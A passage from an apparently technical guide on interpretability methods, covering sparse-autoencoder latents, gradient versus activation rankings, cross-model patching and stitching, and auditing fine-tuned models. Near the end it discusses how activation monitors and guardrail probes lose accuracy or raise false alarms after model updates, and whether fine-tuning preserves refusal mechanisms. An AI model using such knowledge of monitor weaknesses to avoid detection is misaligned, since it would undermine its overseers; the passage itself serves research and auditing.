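
Other examples do suggest that a latent's effect can differ from what its firing would predict. Ronge and colleagues amplified a tennis latent after the words "My favorite sport is". The unedited model chose baseball, a steering coefficient of 1 gave soccer, and a coefficient of 2 gave tennis. At all three strengths they tried, steering with a latent that fires on "Racing Pigeon" made the model name the American robin as an example of a bird. Each result is a single text sampled with one random seed, so the switch to soccer may be chance. The researchers also present these cases as examples, not a survey, so we can't tell how common such mismatches are.

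### Ranking latents by their influence on an answer

Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, made a more systematic comparison. They used reading-comprehension questions that Gemma 2 9B Instruct answers correctly, and ranked the latents of layer 9 in two ways. One ranking used each latent's average activation over the text. The other used a gradient estimate, as in attribution patching, of how much the answer's score would fall without the latent. They then set the top latents to zero and counted how often the model still gave exactly the right answer:

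| Latents removed | Top latents by activation | Top latents by gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% |
| Half as many as fire on the last token | 53.4% | 30.6% |

Firing strength predicts effect to some extent, since removing enough of the most active latents halves the accuracy. But the ten latents with the largest gradient estimates mattered far more than the ten most active ones. Activation was better at identifying latents that could be ignored than latents that mattered. Whether latents were ranked by activation or by gradient estimate, removing the lowest-ranked ones left accuracy at 98 per cent or more.

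The gradient ranking has an advantage because it uses the correct answer to the question on which the latents are tested. In a harder test, Shu and colleagues replaced the top latents for one question with those for another question about the same passage, to see whether the model would answer the second question instead. With ten latents, it did so in 8.0 per cent of cases using the gradient ranking and 4.6 per cent using activation. So inserting even the latents with the largest estimated influence rarely made the model give the second question's answer.

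Ronge and colleagues cite a similar result from Anthropic's 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet, in which the effect of ablating a latent correlated much more closely with a gradient-based estimate than with the latent's activation.

### When the data can't settle the effect

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example from Gemma 2 9B, which assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical method that ranks latents by how well their activations predict the model's success put one latent first and another 23rd out of 39. Ablating the first barely changed the probability, even though the edit was four times as large as ablating the 23rd. Ablating the 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, so that latent had been lowering the probability of the correct answer. Gradients roughly predicted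 both results. The researchers picked this example afterwards, using a rule that favoured cases where the gradient did better, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how often it occurs.

They also prove that no statistic of this kind is guaranteed to work. Suppose a layer has two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, and a researcher records two prompts. The activations are (1, 0) and (3, 0), and the outputs are 1 and 3. The rest of the model might compute $x$, $x + 5y$ or $x - 5y$. All three fit the data, because $y$ is 0 on both prompts. But adding 1 to $y$ would leave the output unchanged in the first case, raise it by 5 in the second and lower it by 5 in the third. Correlations, significance tests and differences between averages use only the recorded activations and outputs, so they cannot distinguish the three.

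The same argument works in any number of dimensions. The differences between the recorded activations span a subspace. If the average edit has a part outside that subspace, we can add to the model's output function a linear term that is zero at every recorded activation and has any slope we like along that part. The data are therefore compatible with an effect of any size and either sign.

Guo and colleagues compared prompts only within groups that had the same task, answer and length. Each group had at most eleven prompts, so its activation differences spanned at most ten dimensions, while the models' residual streams have 768 to 4,096 at each position. In the median case, over 99.9 per cent of the length of a steering edit lay outside the subspace spanned by these differences. Larger groups would capture more of the edit, so this figure reflects the small group sizes as much as the models.

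The proof also concerns only what the data guarantee, so training may still produce networks in which correlations are a decent guide. A researcher who has the model's weights doesn't face the ambiguity, because the gradient gives the output's slope in every direction, including directions in which the recorded activations never vary.

### Three ways a probe goes wrong

To compare firing with effects on the same scale, Guo and colleagues fit a straight-line probe that predicts the output from a latent's "score". The score is how far the activation at the last position points along the latent's decoder direction, which is related to the latent's own activation but not identical to it. If the probe's slope is $\beta$ and an edit changes the score by $m$ on average, the probe predicts an effect of $m\beta$.

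Now let $u$ be the edit to the activation on a given prompt and $g$ the gradient of the output there, with bars for averages over prompts. To first order, the true average effect is $\mathbb{E}[u \cdot g]$. Finally, let $w$ describe how much each coordinate tends to change across prompts when the latent's score rises by 1. The probe's error then splits exactly into three terms:

$$m\beta - \mathbb{E}[u\cdot g] = \underbrace{m(\beta - w\cdot\bar g)}_{\text{curvature}} + \underbrace{(m w-\bar u)\cdot\bar g}_{\text{omitted coordinates}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(u-\bar u)\cdot(g-\bar g)\big]}_{\text{covariance}}$$

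Each term has a simple example with two equally common prompts and, where there are two coordinates, a probe that reads only the first:

| Source of error | Activations | Output | Edit | Probe's prediction | First-order effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | −1 and 1 | $x^3$ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Omitted coordinates | (−1, −1) and (1, 1) | Second coordinate | Add 1 to the first | 1 | 0 |
| Covariance | 0 and 2 | $x^2/4$ | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

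In the curvature example, the line between the two points has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both points. In the second example, the coordinates always rise together in the data, so the probe attributes the second coordinate's effect to the first, even though editing the first alone does nothing. Something similar happens when a latent fires at several positions and the probe reads only the last.

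The covariance example is an ablation. The edit is large on the prompt where the gradient is also large, and multiplying the two averages leaves this out. Steering adds the same vector on every prompt, so its covariance term is zero. The example also shows a limit of gradients. Setting the activation to 0 actually changes the output by 0 on one prompt and −1 on the other, an average of −0.5. The probe's estimate happens to be exactly right, but the gradient estimate is twice the true change because the curve flattens as the activation approaches 0.

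In the experiments, curvature and omitted coordinates accounted for most of the error. For steering, each was typically at least about half as large as the probe's slope. For ablation, covariance contributed only 2 to 11 per cent of the combined size of the terms.

### Predictions compared with real edits

Guo and colleagues tested both kinds of prediction on one layer each of GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using eleven tasks that ranged from naming capitals to subtraction. They measured the output as the log-probability of the correct answer.

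For small steering edits, the gradient had the right sign for all 380 combinations of latent and task selected for large probe slopes. A derivative should predict the effect of a small step, so this mainly confirms that the method works. The probes' predictions, however, were typically 130 to 400 times too large. Selecting for large slopes exaggerates the problem, but even for latents chosen with the statistical ranking from the "Turkish" example, the gradient effect was typically only 3 to 5 per cent of what the probe predicted.

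Larger edits are a fairer test. When the researchers steered by each latent's maximum activation, the gradient had the right sign in 93 to 98 per cent of cases, and the probe in 50 to 83 per cent. At five times that amount, the gradient's estimate was off by more than half its own size in 39 to 74 per cent of cases, depending on the model and how they selected the latents.

When ablating a single latent had any effect, gradients predicted the right sign in 91 to 97 per cent of cases and probes in 17 to 35 per cent. The probes scored below chance partly because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as a miss. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, 29 to 37 per cent of all the latents tested had a clear gradient effect although the probe predicted little or no change. Almost none of these latents fired at the last position, the only one the probe reads.

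A separate comparison of the two predictions excludes such cases. When both predictions were clearly different from zero, they had the same sign for 217 of 331 latent-task combinations (about two-thirds). When the signs agreed, the probe's prediction was typically 7.5 to 11 times the gradient's. So a correlation between a latent's score and the output is some evidence of the direction of the latent's effect, but it is wrong too often to support a claim about any particular latent.

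The choice of method also affects which latents a researcher would pick. Guo and colleagues checked which methods gave the top rank to the latent with the largest actual steering effect, across 28 combinations of model and task. The gradient did so in 16 combinations, the statistical ranking in 3 and the probe slope in 1.

### One latent can have many effects

So far, "the effect" of a latent has meant an average or the result on one prompt. The tests by Hoang and colleagues in Gemma 2 2B, in which only 25 of 10,632 fact-related latents had one consistent effect direction, show how much an average can hide. They removed the same latent in up to 64 contexts, scaled each vector of logit changes to length 1, and computed the average cosine between contexts:

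$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \ne k} v_i \cdot v_k$$

Here $v_i$ is the scaled effect in context $i$, and $n$ is the number of contexts. $C$ is close to 1 if the latent always pushes the logits in the same direction. If $C$ is low, the next step is to look for other patterns, such as effects that flip between two opposite directions, form a few clusters or stay within a small subspace.

Hoang and colleagues compared two kinds of latent. "Value-like" latents help to determine a fact, in this case which country a city is in. "Pointer-like" latents fire consistently while the model carries out an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying a word or applying a made-up rule. They also included latents for a translation task, which needs both an operation and stored knowledge. These are the totals for three autoencoders, counting a pointer-like latent once for each task:

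| Pattern of effects | Value-like | Pointer-like, including translation |
|---|---|---|
| One direction | 25 | 3 |
| Two opposite directions or a few clusters | 26 | 0 |
| Other low-dimensional pattern | 2,032 | 3 |
| Diffuse | 2,589 | 74 |
| No category fitted | 5,960 | 159 |
| Total | 10,632 | 239 |

Few latents in either group had effects along a single direction. The groups differ in the third row, which contains 19 per cent of value-like latents but only about 1 per cent of pointer-like ones. Removing a latent for France might raise the logits of other countries in one sentence and of other languages in another, which would give several related directions. A copying latent's effects change with the word being copied, so they may have no direction in common.

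Hoang and colleagues selected the value-like latents by the effect of editing them and the pointer-like latents by when they fired, so some of the difference between the groups may come from how the latents were selected. The results also cover only one layer of one small model.

Still, the effect of many latents varies with context, so it is better described as a distribution over contexts than as one vector. Suppose two latents help with copying and do exactly the same thing on every prompt. If a researcher measures one on prompts that call for "apple" and the other on prompts that call for "car", the cosine between their effects may be close to 0, even though it would be 1 on the same prompts. Researchers therefore need to measure both components on the same prompts and report which prompts they used.

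When that isn't possible, for example because one set of measurements comes from someone else's prompts, we can use $C$ as a baseline. If a latent's own effects have an average cosine of only 0.2 from one context to the next, we can't expect a second latent, measured in different contexts, to agree with it much better, so a cosine of 0.2 between the two latents isn't evidence that they differ.

### What firing does reveal

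One reply to these studies is that removing latents one at a time makes their effects look less orderly than they are, because several latents may share a function. Another is that firing must give some information about effects, since a latent that doesn't fire on an input can't have any effect there.

Hoang and colleagues' joint ablations, one of which was the earlier example of a good control, support both replies. The researchers chose the pointer-like latents only because they fired on at least 90 per cent of a task's examples and across at least 90 per cent of its prompt templates and word mappings. In all 12 combinations of task and autoencoder, removing a task's selected latents together reduced accuracy more than removing random latents that fired about as often and as strongly. The smallest difference was in a copying task, where accuracy was 95.7 per cent without the selected latents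 and 98.3 per cent without the random ones. One of the largest was in a rule-following task, where accuracy was 17.9 per cent without the 20 selected latents and 92.1 per cent without random sets.

So selecting latents that fired consistently across a varied task did find ones that matter, even though their individual effects were mostly diffuse. The random latents were just as active, so the difference came from firing reliably on this task. However, a drop in accuracy doesn't show that the group pushes the logits in a consistent direction. In a copying task the group almost certainly doesn't, because the correct word changes from prompt to prompt.

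Guo and colleagues also removed latents in sets and examined why their gradient estimates missed the exact result. Interactions between the latents, which reflect shared work, contributed to the error, but they accounted for more than half of it in only one of the four models, Gemma 2 9B.

Guo and colleagues accept that firing-based scores are useful for finding candidates. Gradient estimates can then rule out many pairs that fire together but push in different directions, leaving fewer pairs for exact ablation. If the claim is about a group of latents, the ablation has to remove the whole group at once.

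## Compare effects between two models

Comparing effects is harder when the two latents belong to different models, because the later layers, the coordinates and the tokenizers may all differ. Researchers can intervene on each component in its own model and compare the outputs, copy an activation from one model into the other, or join the two models with a learned map. These methods make different assumptions:

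| Method | Coordinates | Text | Learned map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervene in each model | May differ | Outputs need common tokens or a common rating | None |
| Patch between models | Must match | Positions must match | None |
| Stitch the models together | May differ | Positions must match | Must be too simple to do the computation itself |

### Intervene in each model

The most direct method is to run both models on the same texts, ablate or steer the matched component in each, and compare how their outputs change. Each model uses its own decoder direction, so neither direction has to be rotated into the other model's space. If the vocabularies differ, the researcher can compare only the tokens they share, or let both models write text and rate how strongly a concept appears in it.

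The edits also need comparable strengths. Typical activation sizes differ by a factor of about a thousand across the four models that Ognev and colleagues used to build SharedSAE, so adding a vector of length 10 might overwhelm one model and hardly affect another. They therefore measured the strength of each edit as a multiple of the latent's strong activations in the model being edited.

### Copy an activation from one model into the other

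Cross-model patching runs two models on the same input and replaces a component's activation in one model with that of the same component in the other. Ordinary patching uses one model and two inputs. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash et al., 2024) introduced the cross-model method to find out why two fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B were better than the original at entity tracking, that is, keeping track of facts such as which object is in which box. The fine-tuned models used the same mechanism as the original, with some additional components. Copying the outputs of one group of their attention heads, the "value fetchers", into the original model made it perform as well as the fine-tuned ones.

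The later layers in this experiment belonged to the original model, so the original model could evidently use the better activations. But the value fetchers themselves may not have improved. They may only have received better information from earlier layers. According to *Weight Patching* (2026), cross-model activation patching identifies where information takes effect during a run. Fine-tuning may have changed the weights somewhere else.

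Patching can also miss a change in a component's effect. In the earlier example, fine-tuning left latent A's activations unchanged but altered the later layers, so that A pushed the model towards answering instead of refusing. Copying A's contribution from one version to the other would change nothing, because the two vectors are identical, but ablating A in each version would reveal the opposite effects.

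A researcher can separate the two kinds of change by combining each version's activation with each version's later layers. Suppose that fine-tuning also doubled A's strength from 4 to 8. These would be A's effects on the gap between "Sorry" and "You":

| | Original later layers | Fine-tuned later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Original activation | +3 | −3 |
| Fine-tuned activation | +6 | −6 |

Moving down a column shows the effect of the stronger activation, and moving along a row shows the effect of the changed layers.

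Patching requires shared coordinates, so it suits a model and its fine-tuned version. In the earlier example, the two models differ only by a 90-degree rotation. Copying latent A's direction from the second model into the first without undoing that rotation would halve its effect on the "Sorry" logit, from 0.5 to 0.25 per unit. If the rotation were 180 degrees, copying the direction this way would reverse the effect. A failed patch between unrelated models is therefore not evidence that their components differ.

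Most uses of the method have compared related models. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) applies it to GPT-2 small after fine-tuning on correct and corrupted versions of the name task. One corrupted version trains the model to produce a name that isn't in the prompt, which targets the copying done by the name mover heads.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares three copies of one Qwen model, fine-tuned separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. It uses replacement and transfer between the copies to test whether the attention heads it identified matter to the misbehaviour. A fourth copy, fine-tuned on harmless medical advice, is a useful control because an effect that also appears there probably comes from fine-tuning in general.

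### Join the models with a learned map

In stitching, a researcher runs the first part of one model, passes its activations through a learned map, and feeds the result into the last part of another model. If the combined model performs well, the first model's activations contain the information the second model's later layers need. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) scores a stitch by dividing the combined model's accuracy by the second model's normal accuracy.

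Almudévar and Ortega prove that stitching in one direction is not enough to establish equivalence. The input to a layer can always be stitched to that layer's output, because the layer itself is a suitable map. But if the layer discards information, no map can recover the input from the output. They therefore stitch in both directions and keep the lower score. In 12,459 comparisons between layers of image-recognition models, the two directions often gave quite different scores.

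The power of the map matters just as much. Suppose that model 1 stores two properties of a text, each as +1 or −1, and model 2 stores only their product. If all four combinations are equally common, the best linear map from model 1 to model 2 always outputs 0 and explains none of the variance. A small neural network could multiply the two properties and explain all of it. The stitched model would then work perfectly even though model 1 never calculated the product, because the map would calculate it.

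Almudévar and Ortega prove a general version of this for maps that reconstruct one model's activations from the other's: allowing more maps never lowers the similarity score. In their experiments, maps that could only rotate gave the lowest scores, maps that could rotate and rescale gave higher ones, and unrestricted affine maps (linear maps plus a constant) gave the highest. A stitching result therefore tells us little unless we know which type of map was used.

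A useful control is to fit the same kind of map to the first model's token embeddings, or to an untrained network. If the second model performs equally well with these maps, the map or the later layers probably account for most of the performance. Training the map to reproduce the second model's activations is also safer than training it to maximise the task score, because a map trained on the score might rely on pathways that the second model doesn't normally use, as trained patching directions sometimes do.

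Stitching compares whole layers, even when it succeeds with a simple map. A linear map can combine hundreds of latents to reproduce one, so a successful stitch doesn't show that any particular pair of latents has the same effect.

### One dictionary for four models

SharedSAE, from September 2026, most directly tests whether latents that fire together in different models also act alike. Ognev and colleagues trained one dictionary of 32,768 latents on Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, which come from different developers and have different tokenizers. They used a layer about 85 per cent of the way through each model. Each latent has a separate encoder vector and decoder direction in each model.

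The latents match well on the read side. When each model selected its active latents independently, the median Pearson correlation between the two models' activations was 0.785. For separately trained autoencoders, it was 0.428 when each latent was paired with its best match in the other model. Two autoencoders trained on the same model from different starting points reached 0.770. On Wikipedia, which was not used to train the dictionary, the correlation was 0.72.

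Some of this agreement comes from the training objective, which rewards the dictionary when one model's activations can reconstruct another's. In an earlier version of the experiment, removing that reward lowered the correlation from 0.874 to 0.698, which is still substantial.

To compare meanings, Ognev and colleagues described each latent from its top texts in each model, without looking at the other models' descriptions. All four descriptions named the same concept for 88 of 90 latents and partly agreed for the other two. The 90 came from a pool of 280 candidates, most of them chosen because many models used them and their activations correlated well, so 88 out of 90 is not an estimate of agreement across the whole dictionary.

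The test of effects used the same pool of 280. In each model, the researchers added the latent's own decoder direction at four times its typical strong activation, then listed the 30 tokens whose logits rose most on average. The median overlap between two models' lists was 0.19, compared with 0.00 for mismatched latents. An overlap of 0.19 means about six shared tokens if we divide by the length of one list, or about ten if we divide by the number of different tokens in both.

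The latents clearly do something related, since mismatched ones promoted almost none of the same tokens. But the overlap is low for a group selected mostly for matching activations.

Comparing strings of text understates the agreement between the two models. A latent for geological strata promoted "sedimentary" and "stratigraphic" in Gemma and the equivalent Chinese words in Qwen, which count as no overlap. The tokenizers may also split a promoted word differently, so the two lists don't match. A cut-off at 30 tokens also treats a token ranked 31st as if the latent didn't promote it.

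Some of the disagreement is real, though. Latents that respond to fragments of words promoted incoherent lists in every model. We can't easily tell how much of the remaining gap is real, because we don't know how much overlap to expect from two latents that do exactly the same thing. Ognev and colleagues could estimate that overlap by splitting the texts in half and comparing one model with itself, or by comparing matched latents from two dictionaries for the same model.

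The strength of the intervention may also matter, since four times a strong activation is well outside a latent's normal range. The overlap rose to 0.27 when the researchers used the logit lens, which leaves out the later layers. This suggests that the later layers of different models turn similar directions into less similar outputs, although the lens has the same problem with strings.

Ognev and colleagues also calculated Arad and colleagues' input and output scores for each latent. Across pairs of models, the input scores had an average correlation of 0.52 and the output scores 0.48. These figures are too close to show that effects agree less than triggers do. Correlated output scores also don't show that two latents have the same effect, because both could score high while promoting different tokens. Input scores depend partly on the decoder direction as well as on what triggers a latent.

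Another evaluation better separates activations from effects by scoring each description on how well it fitted the latent's activations and on whether changing the latent changed the described behaviour. Ognev and colleagues compared these scores between models. Three measures based on activations had correlations of about 0.9, while the measure based on intervention had a correlation of 0.37 or 0.46, depending on how they chose the descriptions. A latent that was easy to recognise in one model was usually easy to recognise in another, but control over the behaviour in one model predicted control in another much less well.

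### Steering towards the same concept

Steering gave more encouraging results. Ognev and colleagues chose 12 latents with descriptions, amplified them in all four models, and generated continuations of 16 prompts. A panel of language models then judged whether each text contained the concept and rated its coherence from 1 to 5, without knowing which texts had been steered. The table gives the range across models:

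| Dose, relative to a strong activation | Increase in share of texts with the concept | Coherence when steered | Coherence without steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16–0.22 | 3.0–3.3 | 3.1–3.6 |
| 2 | 0.30–0.42 | 2.2–2.7 | 3.8–4.3 |
| 4 | about 0.5 | No longer fluent | 3.8–4.3 |

The coherence ratings leave out Gemma, whose texts scored badly even without steering. The unsteered ratings differ because the researchers penalised repetition at the lowest dose but not at the higher ones.

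Random latents of the same strength changed the share of texts with the concept by at most 0.04, so the effect came from the chosen directions. Even the lowest dose moved every model towards the intended concepts on average, with little loss of coherence. That dose is within the latents' natural range, so its results are better evidence about their normal function than those from the test at four times that strength.

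The averages hide differences between latents. At a dose of 2, latents for geological strata and for text in capital letters worked in all four models, while those for religion, war reporting and nutrition worked in three. Latents for month names, large quantities and the years in citations didn't work in any model at any dose. A latent can detect month names without making the model produce them, so these latents may well detect the same things in all four models.

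The steering results are compatible with the low token overlap, because two models can both write about geology while choosing different next words. A researcher who wants a latent that introduces the same topic in several models has good reason to try a shared one. But the results don't support the claim that the latent raises the same tokens by the same amounts in each model, and Ognev and colleagues conclude only that the functions are partly aligned.

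They also tested the whole dictionary in a way that resembles stitching. They took one model's active latents, decoded them with a second model's directions, and ran the second model's later layers on the result. They scored the second model's prediction loss on a scale where 0 is the loss when the layer's activations are replaced with their average and 1 is the loss when they are left unchanged. The average score was 0.94, compared with 0.95 to 0.97 when the second model used its own latents.

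That is a very small drop in accuracy for a swap between models. However, the divergence from the second model's normal predictions roughly doubled, from 0.27–0.32 to 0.45–0.65. A model can therefore predict text almost as accurately while giving noticeably different probabilities to individual tokens. The test also swaps all the active latents together, so errors in some may cancel out or have little effect compared with the others.

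### One latent at several training checkpoints

Checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in training, are easier to compare because the tokenizer and training data stay the same. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders on two or three checkpoints at a time, using models with about a billion parameters. They measured how each latent affected subject-verb agreement, for example whether the model gave "have" a higher probability than "has" after "The octopi".

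Their measure starts from the log-probability of the wrong verb minus that of the right one. A latent's indirect effect (IE) at a checkpoint is the increase in this difference when the latent is set to zero. If removing a latent changes the difference from −2 to −1.5, its indirect effect is 0.5, and the latent was helping the model to choose correctly. Bayazit and colleagues estimated these effects by averaging gradients at ten points between zero and the normal activation, then calculated each checkpoint's share:

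$$\text{RelIE}_c = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_c|}{\sum_{c'} |\mathrm{IE}_{c'}|}$$

Each latent has the same activation at every checkpoint, so comparing activations would show no change, but the latents' effects did change. One latent in Pythia responds to "man", including in words such as "manned". The shares of its effect at the three checkpoints were 0.52 after 1 billion training tokens, 0.01 after 4 billion and 0.46 after 286 billion. A latent for prepositions had almost all of its effect at the last checkpoint.

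Bayazit and colleagues checked their estimates by ablating the ten most important latents for each task, one at a time. The average rank correlation between the relative effects of these ablations and the estimated shares was 0.945 in Pythia and 0.952 in another model, OLMo. For relative decoder norm, the usual crosscoder score, the correlations were 0.787 and 0.843. In one Pythia comparison, the norm's correlation was only 0.316, compared with 0.934 for the estimated shares. The norm did slightly better than the estimated shares in some OLMo comparisons, but it is a less dependable guide to when a latent matters.

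The formula uses absolute values, which is a serious limitation for testing equivalence. Suppose a latent has an indirect effect of +0.4 at one checkpoint and −0.4 at a later one. It first helps the model choose the right verb and later makes the wrong one more likely, but each checkpoint's share is 0.5, so the latent looks equally shared. Comparisons should include the signed effects alongside the shares to show such reversals.

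### A signal that models share but may not use

Usama and Chang tested whether information shared by several models affects their answers. They trained a linear probe on one model's activations to predict whether that model would answer a question correctly, then used the probe to predict whether a second model would. The average accuracy was 66 per cent, compared with 55 per cent when they shuffled the labels. Always guessing the more common outcome would have scored 62.9 per cent, so the probe improved on that baseline by only about 3 percentage points.

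Usama and Chang don't describe a map between the two models' coordinates, so it is difficult to know what their probe measured when they transferred it to the second model.

Next, they removed the directions that the probe used, and only 1.5 per cent of the answers changed. This is limited evidence that the models don't use the signal, because the test included only the five questions that all 14 models answered correctly. If they tested each model once on each question, that makes 70 answers, of which about one changed.

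Usama and Chang then repeated the test on questions that at least 10 of the 14 models had answered correctly, using 60 to 100 questions for each of eight models. On average, 5.5 per cent of answers changed, with a range of 3 to 7 per cent across models. This is the better estimate, but they don't report what happens after removing the same number of random directions, so we can't tell whether the changes come from losing this signal in particular or from general damage to the model.

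Setting individual attention heads to zero changed up to 63.3 per cent of one model's answers. This shows that ablation can change the answers, but a head carries much more than information about correctness, so zeroing one is not a suitable control for removing a few directions.

The small effect also has a simpler possible explanation. A probe that predicts correctness may be detecting how hard a question is. A model could represent difficulty without using it to choose an answer, so removing that representation would change little. The study illustrates why researchers should test a shared signal by intervention, but it is weak evidence about how often shared signals go unused.

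Usama and Chang's comparison of whole layers seems to support a split between reading and writing. Similarity between models was 0.875 before the layer at which a probe could first predict correctness, and 0.274 after it. But they also report 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.274.

### When similar representations guarantee similar function

Almudévar and Ortega prove that similar representations do imply similar function, but they define function in a particular way. Let $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ be the activations of two models, $Y$ the correct answer, $h_2$ the rest of model 2, and $s$ a map from a permitted set. The usable information that $Z_2$ adds to $Z_1$ is

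$$\max\Big(0,\; \min_s \mathrm{CE}\big(Y, h_2(s(Z_1))\big) - \mathrm{CE}\big(Y, h_2(Z_2)\big)\Big)$$

Here CE is the cross-entropy, the usual measure of prediction loss. If model 2 alone has a loss of 0.5 and the best stitch has a loss of 0.7, then the stitched activations carry 0.2 less information about the answer than model 2's own activations. Two representations are functionally similar if stitching loses none of this information in either direction.

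The paper then proves that if permitted maps can convert each representation into the other without loss, the two are functionally similar for every task whose answer depends only on the input. The proof requires that applying one permitted map after another gives another permitted map. The reverse is false because two models can keep the same information about an answer while differing in everything else.

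Similarity also depends on how detailed the task is. Two models that are similar on a detailed task must also be similar on any simpler task derived from it, but the reverse doesn't hold. For example, models that keep the same information about the next token also keep the same information about whether it begins a refusal, but models that match on refusals may still differ on the wording.

The main difficulty for a claim about matched components is that this kind of function describes what someone could predict from the activations, not what the model does with them. If the fine-tuning that reversed latent A left all the activations at A's layer unchanged, the two versions of the chat model would be perfectly similar by this definition, even though one refuses and the other answers.

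The guarantee also requires a perfect conversion. In SharedSAE, reconstructions of one model's activations from another's explained about 75 per cent of the variance, and the remaining 25 per cent could contain whatever matters for a given output. Almudévar and Ortega's experiments support the theory for image models with the same type of architecture, but didn't include transformers.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) examines whether two models use the same algorithm. In this paper, an interpretation is a human-readable account of an algorithm, and its implementations are the circuits that fit that account. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations.

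Sun and Toneva test whether two models share an algorithm without writing down either algorithm. They make variants of each model by changing components that don't affect its behaviour on the task, then check whether a model is closer to its own variant or to the other model. They measure distance by the error of linear maps between the models' activations. If the models share an algorithm, each result should be equally likely. Their "congruity" score is 1 when the results are equally likely and 0 when every model is always closer to its own variant.

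They first tried the method on networks they had built to check whether a list of ten numbers was a permutation of 1 to 10. Four of their algorithms sorted the list and two counted its elements. Different sorting algorithms had an average congruity of 0.43 with each other, but only 0.01 with the counting algorithms. On the name task, congruity was 0.73 among GPT-2 models, 0.92 among Pythia models, and 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with earlier work that found different circuits in the two families. The method used those known circuits to decide which components to change, so it still requires finding a circuit first.

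Sun and Toneva also prove limits in both directions. If $d_{\text{repr}}$ is the distance between the representations and $d_{\text{interp}}$ the distance between the interpretations, then under their assumptions

$$\frac{d_{\text{repr}} - (\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta)}{\Lambda + 1} \;\le\; d_{\text{interp}} \;\le\; \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + d_{\text{repr}} + 2\omega + \delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta$$

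The terms $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ measure how much the implementations of each interpretation can vary. The $\delta$ terms measure how far the representations are from a linear relationship with the output, and $\omega$ is the error in recovering circuit differences from representations. $\Lambda$ limits how much a small change in the circuit can alter the representation, and $\Delta$ limits the difference between the two models' outputs.

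The lower limit means that sufficiently different representations rule out equivalent interpretations. If the representations are 5 apart, the $\delta$ and $\Delta$ terms add up to 2, and $\Lambda = 2$, the interpretations must be at least 1 apart. The upper limit gives weaker evidence of equivalence. If $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are both 3 and the error terms add up to 1, the interpretations can be up to 7 apart even when the representations are identical. A vague interpretation has many possible implementations, so its $\kappa$ is large and similar representations provide little information about it.

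The theorem also assumes that the two models' outputs are similar, with $\Delta$ limiting how far apart they can be. It therefore can't show that models with matching representations behave alike. Neither this result nor Almudévar and Ortega's applies to a single pair of latents, so showing that two matched latents have the same effect still requires an intervention in each model.

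## Judge an audit or model-diffing claim

Auditors who compare a fine-tuned model with its original tend to make the same few claims about its components, and some of these claims need much more evidence than others. The table gives the minimum evidence needed for each.

| Claim | Least evidence needed | Is a read-side match enough? |
|---|---|---|
| "This label carries over" | Both components fire on the same texts, including unusual ones | Yes, if the label describes what triggers the component |
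| "This monitor will still fire" | Hit rate and false-alarm rate on the updated model, at the threshold in use | Yes, if the firing strengths match too |
| "This mechanism is unchanged" | Ablation effects with the same direction and size in both versions, within a tolerance set in advance, and a check for backups | No |
| "This feature is new" | A search of the old model that finds no counterpart in any direction, and a steering test of whether the old model already responds to the feature | No, though a match can show that the old model already detected the same thing |
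| "This feature causes the behaviour" | Ablating it weakens the behaviour, and ablating equally active components does not | No |

A lopsided relative decoder norm can't establish that a feature is new, because crosscoder training can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model. Recorded activations and outputs can't establish a cause either, since Guo and colleagues proved that they may determine neither the size nor the sign of an intervention's effect.

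### Labels and monitors

Most tests of monitors use linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of a model's activations and raise an alarm when the sum is high enough. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two chat models, froze the probes, and tested them again after the models changed. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Fine-tuning lowered AUC by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54 per cent of cases, depending on the type of fine-tuning. Quantization, which stores the weights less precisely, caused a drop that large in about 2 per cent. Retraining the probes on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so fine-tuning had mostly moved the information rather than erased it.

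Probes for private information failed most often (57 per cent of cases) and refusal probes least often (8 per cent). Duan trained the refusal probes to distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones that look dangerous. A model might still make that distinction after it had stopped refusing, so the probes' low failure rate doesn't show that refusal itself was stable.

A probe can raise many more false alarms after a model update even if its AUC barely changes. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds that flagged 1 per cent of harmless prompts and kept them fixed through 16 public model updates. In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent, but AUC changed by no more than 0.0058 in the 18 main comparisons. AUC depends only on how the prompts rank, so it stays the same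 if every score rises equally, even though more harmless prompts then cross the threshold. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts restored the intended rate in all nine comparisons from the first phase of the study.

Activation correlation has a similar weakness. Suppose a latent fires on the same requests after fine-tuning, but with strength 2 instead of 4. The correlation is still 1, but an alarm with a threshold of 3 will no longer go off.

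### Did fine-tuning leave a refusal latent intact?

Suppose a company fine-tunes a chat model on medical dialogues. An auditor trains one autoencoder on the original model and another on the fine-tuned one, and finds a pair of latents that fire on requests the original refuses. The refusal score is the logit of "Sorry" minus that of "You". These measurements are invented:

| Measurement | Result |
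|---|---|
| Activation correlation (uncentred) | 0.95 |
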